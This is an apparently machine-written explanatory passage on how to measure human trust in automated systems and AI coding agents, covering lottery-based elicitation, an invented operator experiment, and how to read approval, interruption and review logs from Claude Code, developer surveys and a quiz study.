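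This choice still depends on the participant's self-confidence as well as their belief in the system. To measure belief in the system separately, the tester can offer a lottery in place of the participant's own answer. The participant states the lowest chance of winning $2 that they would accept instead of a bet that pays $2 if the system is right. The tester draws a random percentage from 0 to 100. If it is at or above the stated chance, the participant plays a lottery with the drawn chance of winning $2. Otherwise, the participant receives $2 if the system is right.

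Suppose a participant believes that the system has a 70% chance of being right. If they state 80% and the tester draws 75%, they have to depend on the system's 70% instead of getting a 75% chance. If they state 60% and the tester draws 65%, they get a 65% chance instead of the system's 70%. They do best by stating 70%. This holds whether or not they like taking risks, because the prize is always $2 and only the chance of winning it differs. The same procedure, applied to the participant's own answers, measures self-confidence.

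A participant who states 80% for the system and 65% for themselves, but never delegates, must have some reason other than expected accuracy, which may be that they enjoy being in control. The procedure assumes that participants understand it, believe the draw is fair, and care only about winning the money. It also measures only a belief about performance. An operator's bets on $2 prizes may not show what they would do with an expensive batch.

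Paid verification starts with the system's output and offers a check at a price. Suppose that a participant loses $10 if they let a wrong output through, and that the check always finds and corrects an error. They should buy it when

believed chance of error × $10 > price of the check

A participant who buys the check at $2 but not at $3 believes the system's chance of error is between 20% and 30%. The check's main advantage over delegation is that the decision to buy it doesn't depend on self-confidence, because the check corrects the output however good the participant is at the task.

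The range depends on several assumptions. If the participant thinks the check finds only 80% of errors, the same purchases imply a chance of error between 25% and 37.5%. Cautious people will also pay more than the rule predicts, so they may appear distrustful. The tester can measure this caution by selling checks on a device that everyone knows errs in exactly 20% of cases. Someone who pays $3 for a check on that device, where the expected loss is $2, is probably cautious about losses in general. Participants must also spend their own money on checks, since a person whose employer pays has no reason to save money by trusting the system.

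The timing of the offer to buy a check affects what the purchase measures. A participant who buys the check before seeing the output reveals a general belief about the system, while one who buys it afterwards may have noticed something odd in that particular output. Researchers should also offer paid checks in a separate session where everyone has to start from the system's output. If participants can choose whether to use the system, the option to buy a check makes the system more attractive, and people who would never use its unchecked outputs might begin to use it.

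### A two-by-two example

For the main test, suppose the company randomly assigns 160 operators to four groups of 40. Two groups practise with a version of the program that is right 95% of the time, and two with a version that is right 70% of the time. For each version, one group can choose between the program's settings and manual work, and the other must start from the program's settings. Operators in all four groups handle 100 batches each and can choose to check any recommendation by opening the sensor readings behind it, which takes 20 seconds. All the results below are invented.

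| Group | Batches using the program | Used outputs checked | Trust, 0 to 100 | Self-confidence, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, 95% reliable | 80% | 15% | 78 | 65 |
| Optional, 70% reliable | 40% | 55% | 48 | 65 |
| Mandated, 95% reliable | 99% | 20% | 76 | 64 |
| Mandated, 70% reliable | 98% | 60% | 47 | 66 |

When use is optional, operators use the better version 40 percentage points more than the poor one. When use is mandated, the difference is 1 point, so the mandate hides nearly all of their response to reliability. Their trust ratings still differ between versions, by 30 points when use is optional and 29 when it is mandated, and their rate of checking differs by 40 percentage points in both cases. The mandate also raises use of the poor version from 40% to 98%, while trust in it stays about the same.

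Small differences in the table deserve less attention. If individual trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mandate's effect on average trust across both versions could be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5 (a 95% confidence interval). The test therefore rules out a large effect on trust but not a modest one. The number of operators, 160, limits the precision of this estimate even with 16,000 batches, because each operator's ratings tend to be similar to one another.

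Operators under the mandate may check slightly more often because they have to use the program even on batches where they doubt it most. Operators with a choice can avoid it on those batches, so they use fewer outputs that they would want to check. The higher rate of checking under the mandate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that compulsion makes people suspicious.

These results favour a trust explanation for the difference in optional use, but they don't prove it. Random assignment shows that reliability changed both use and ratings, but use could have changed for a reason other than trust, such as the extra work a poor program creates. The trust explanation would be stronger if the groups report similar workloads and if individual operators use the program more when their own rating has just risen. The tester could also give half of the operators on the 95% version a truthful record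 of its past results. Both halves have the same program, so fewer errors couldn't explain a rise in use among those who saw the record.

Now suppose the ratings and the results under the mandate were the same as in the table, but the groups with a choice used the program at different rates.

| Likely explanation | Optional use, 95% reliable | Optional use, 70% reliable | What else the tester finds |
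|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | 97% | 95% | Most operators expect a reprimand if they refuse |
| Cost | 30% | 25% | Use of the better version rises to 78% when starting it takes 5 seconds instead of 60 |
| Self-confidence | 35% | 10% | Self-confidence is 90 instead of 65, and use of the better version rises to 75% on unfamiliar products |

In the compulsion case, use is formally optional but not optional in practice. Operators rate the poor version 30 points lower than the good one and check it far more often, but they use it almost as much. If they had said they felt free to refuse, the tester would need to look for another pressure, such as too little time for manual work.

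In the start-time case, the rise in use from 30% to 78% shows that most of the disuse came from the minute it took to start the program. Testing only a group with a slow start could not have shown this, because distrust or a preference for manual work might also have produced the 30%. The tester has to change the start time and keep everything else the same.

In the self-confidence case, operators think they can beat even the better version on products they know well. They are less sure of themselves on unfamiliar products, so they turn to the program. They may also have come to trust the program more on those products, so the tester should ask them to rate both their trust and their self-confidence again before drawing a conclusion. Comparing their self-confidence with their unaided results would show whether that confidence was justified.

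Several of these causes can operate at once, so real results will rarely be this clear. The table below shows what can be concluded from each pattern and which measurement would test that conclusion further.

| Observed pattern | Conclusion it permits | Further measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optional use and trust both fall with reliability, while self-confidence, workload and costs stay level | Lower trust probably explains at least part of the fall in use | Change trust with a truthful record of results while reliability stays the same |
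| Mandated use stays high, while trust falls and checking rises | People are using a system that they trust less | Make use optional for a trial period |
| Use is nearly 100% at both levels of reliability although it is nominally optional | Use says little about trust | Ask whether people feel free to refuse, and test whether they can do the work by hand |
| Optional use is low but trust is high | Low trust is an unlikely reason for the disuse | Reduce the time and effort of using the system, and measure self-confidence |
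| Optional use falls as self-confidence rises, while trust stays level | People may prefer their own work to a system they still trust | Compare self-confidence with unaided results, and vary the difficulty of the task |
| Use changes but trust ratings don't | The change in use is not evidence of a change in trust | Look for changes in workload, costs and stakes, and test whether the ratings respond to a known change in reliability |
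| Trust ratings change but use doesn't | Trust may have changed too little to alter the choice, or the choice may not be free | Vary the cost of refusing, or offer paid delegation |
| Checking is frequent in every group | Duty, habit or low cost may explain the checking | Remove any requirement to check, and charge for checks in a separate session |
| Overrides fall after the system improves, but people reject right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before | Fewer errors explain the fall, and it is not evidence of greater trust | Compare trust ratings from before and after the improvement |

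## Reading usage and approval logs from AI assistants and agents

A company without time for such a test may still have detailed logs, especially if its staff use AI assistants or agents. An assistant suggests text or code that the user can accept, edit or ignore. An agent takes actions itself, such as changing files and running commands, while the user supervises. Most of the evidence below comes from software developers.

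### What the logs record

| Logged event | Tempting interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts a suggestion | Trust | Routine work, a wish to try the code before judging it, or an employer who counts accepted lines |
| User edits a suggestion | Doubt | House style, or a change of mind about what they wanted |
| User approves an action by hand | Trust | Habit after many requests, or a run of harmless actions |
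| User lets the agent act without approval | Strong trust | A default setting, or too many steps to approve |
| User interrupts the agent | Distrust | Slowness, new information or close supervision |
| User abandons a session | Distrust | They already had what they needed, or someone called them away |

Accepting a suggestion commits a developer to very little, because they can delete it a moment later. Suppose an assistant suggests 100 lines of code, and a developer accepts 90 and later deletes 50 of them. The acceptance rate is 90%, but only 40% of the suggested lines remain. The analyst needs a rule for counting later changes, like the 48-hour rule that hospital researchers applied to repeated prescriptions.

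### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. Neither figure measures trust in the agent, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, and a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else.

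To find out how carefully people read approval requests, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have answered so many, would explain that fall, but so would growing trust, since 50 harmless requests in a row are a reason to expect another harmless one. A break could help separate the two, because it should restore tired testers' attention but leave their trust much as it was. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so approving a command required little trust. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval, which is another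 reason for an independent group to repeat the study.

### How approval and interruption change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

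An analyst might conclude from the approvals alone that trust had doubled, or from the interruptions alone that distrust had nearly doubled. Anthropic attributes both increases to users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users tend to let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something goes wrong.

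The same objection can therefore appear in the log as a rejected request under manual approval and as an interruption under automatic approval. Neither the rejection rate nor the interruption rate alone can measure trust, because each depends on which method of supervision the user has chosen. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval, and sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns. If automatic sessions rise from 20% to 40% of all sessions, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though users interrupt no more often under either setting. The real difference between the settings is probably smaller, and if so, the change of method would explain only part of such a rise.

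Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It interprets the gradual increase in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have changed the setting to suit their preferences.

The most experienced users were also an unusual group. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Their departure would raise the rate of automatic approval among the remaining users even if nobody's opinion changed.

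Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to classify 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude inferred these reasons from the sessions, and they are not the users' own explanations, but they make it hard to treat every interruption as a sign of distrust.

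Task mix can also affect how closely people supervise agents. Anthropic estimates that people were involved in 87% of the actions of agents other companies built on its models when the tasks were the simplest, and 67% when they were highly complex. People probably don't trust an agent more to write a compiler than to edit one line of code, but approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps.

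A better agent also gives people fewer reasons to step in. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer errors could explain much of the drop in interventions.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Logs would therefore show a jump in automatic approval between July and September that many users never chose. Even users who did choose auto mode may trust the automated check more than they trust the agent.

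### What developers report about their trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year about their use of AI tools and their trust in them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes the 2025 sample, and Libnanews' *Developers* describes the 2026 sample. Our World in Data gives the wording of the questions about use.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
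|---|---|---|
| Sample | 49,009 responses from 166 countries | 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries |
| Dates | 29 May to 23 June | 23 June to 5 August |
| Question about use | "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" | "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" |
| Reported use | 47.1% daily and another 17.7% weekly | 65.9% use coding assistants or agents |
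| Reported trust | 46% don't trust the accuracy of AI output | Almost half trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% trust it for important decisions |

Developers' use of AI tools rose in 2025 while their trust in them fell. The share who used the tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, and the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Accounts of the survey differ on the share who trusted the tools' accuracy, but they show a similar decline. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%, and Jeffrey's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* reports a fall from 40% to 29%.

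In 2025, 64.8% of respondents used AI at least weekly, and 46% distrusted its accuracy. These figures add up to 110.8%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 10.8% used AI weekly or more while distrusting its accuracy. The actual overlap could be much larger, but these totals don't show its size.

The difference between 33% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026 doesn't show a collapse in trust, because the 2025 question was about accuracy and the 6.6% is about important decisions. The answers about verification are also hard to classify, because a developer who trusts AI only when they can easily check its work may need very little trust. Both surveys relied on volunteers recruited largely through Stack Overflow's own channels, and only 17,464 people answered the 2026 question about use.

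The wording of a question also affects how much distrust a survey finds. *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (@IT, 2026, in Japanese) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work, conducted by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. "Fully" is a high standard, and many developers might not fully trust a colleague's code either. Yet only 48% always checked the code before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). At least 48% therefore lacked full trust in the code but sometimes committed it unchecked, so a missing check is weak evidence of trust.

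Some developers feel compelled to use AI even when their employer doesn't require it, and their logs would show this use as voluntary. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a software engineer who believes he will be left behind if he doesn't keep up, though his manager doesn't push him to use AI.

### Output under a mandate

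*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

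Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed at the date of the mandate, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that individual developers' output grew to 1.46 times its earlier level. The typical pull request also became larger, so developers weren't reaching the target just by splitting up their work.

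The study gives good evidence that developers produced more code with AI, although they chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. It doesn't show that developers trusted AI more, because He and colleagues analysed logs, not reported trust, and a mandate can raise use without raising trust. A lack of logged use doesn't prove that a developer didn't use AI, either. The main analysis included 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, but some of them may have used other tools that left no usage logs.

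The review records could also mislead someone looking for evidence of trust. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers might have come to trust AI-written code, but the number of pull requests also grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share with comments would have fallen to about 19% (39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1). The actual share was slightly higher, so a shortage of reviewers' time could explain the whole fall.

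He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company labelled AI-authored with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers who trusted AI-written code more than other code would probably have spent less effort on it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

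### Quiz teams that could mute their AI

Workplace logs rarely record what a user would have answered without AI, or whether the AI was right. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded both in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team chose two agents for a game. In one phase, an agent could answer for the team without approval, and a wrong answer could cost points and shut the team out of that question. The team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. In the other phase, the team gave an initial answer, saw both agents' suggestions, and then chose a final answer.

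Teams missed help in 3.9% of cases and were misled in 1.7%. Both rates come from the 1,440 decisions about suggestions, not the 387 about muting. A team was misled if it gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one, so the 1.7% is a share of only the decisions in which the team was initially right. Those made up 42.8% of the 1,440, or about 616, which means teams were misled in only about 10 cases.

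The denominator for missed help is less clear, because Gor and colleagues describe the 3.9% in two ways. In one place it is a share of opportunities for help, meaning cases where the team was wrong and an agent was right. Their accuracy figures imply about 553 such cases, so teams would have missed help in about 22. Elsewhere it is a share of all initially wrong answers, of which there were about 824, so the number of missed cases would be about 32.

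When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5%. Those teams may have trusted the agents a great deal but followed the wrong one, so the higher rate of missed help doesn't show that the teams trusted the agents too little. Self-confidence also mattered, since teams adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it.

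One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. The most common reason was agreement between the agents (54.8%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35.0%). An agent's reputation, the reason closest to trust in a particular system, accounted for 2.0%. Reputation may have mattered more than this, since players don't voice every reason, but a log of accepted answers would have contained none of these reasons.

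One user can make opposite choices about the same agent. A muted agent still offered suggestions in the other phase, so a team could mute it for answering too hastily and later adopt its answer. Teams muted agents later than the best possible moment in 73% of cases. Gor and colleagues identified that moment with knowledge of every question and answer in the game, while the players had to see some mistakes first, so late muting does not necessarily indicate excessive trust.

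### Reading an invented log

Suppose that 20 developers use a coding agent that asks for approval by default. In June their company makes automatic approval the default for anyone who hasn't chosen a setting. The log contains the following totals.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with automatic approval | 80 of 400 (20%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Turns interrupted | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 450 of 6,000 (7.5%) |
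| Requests for approval rejected | 192 of 6,400 (3%) | 99 of 6,600 (1.5%) |
| Sessions from which the developer kept no code | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

Ten developers had chosen their own setting before June. They used automatic approval in 30% of sessions in both months (60 of 200, then 90 of 300). Among the other ten, automatic approval rose from 10% to 60% of sessions (20 of 200, then 180 of 300). The new default therefore probably caused the whole rise, so the rise is not evidence of greater trust. The second group also switched back to manual approval in 120 sessions in September. Those switches are better evidence of the developers' attitudes than the 180 sessions in which they kept the default, because each switch required a deliberate act.

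The overall interruption rate rose only because developers did more of their work under automatic approval. In both months, they interrupted 3% of turns under manual approval and 13% under automatic approval, so the rise isn't evidence of growing distrust either.

The fall in rejected requests is harder to interpret, because developers may trust the agent more, they may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may be making fewer bad ones. A reviewer can test the last explanation by judging a random sample of approved and rejected requests from each month. Sessions in which the developer kept no code may have failed, or the developer may only have wanted an explanation.

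The company then has to ask the developers:

- Did you know that the default had changed, and did you feel free to change it back?
- When you went back to manual approval, what were you working on, and what were you worried about?
- Do you still read each request before you approve it?
- When you ended a session without keeping any code, had you got what you wanted?
- How much do you trust the agent to edit files, and how much to run commands?

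Nobody asked the last question in March, so the answers can show how much the developers trust the agent now but not whether their trust has changed. To measure the effect of the next change of default, the company should ask that question shortly before the change and again afterwards.
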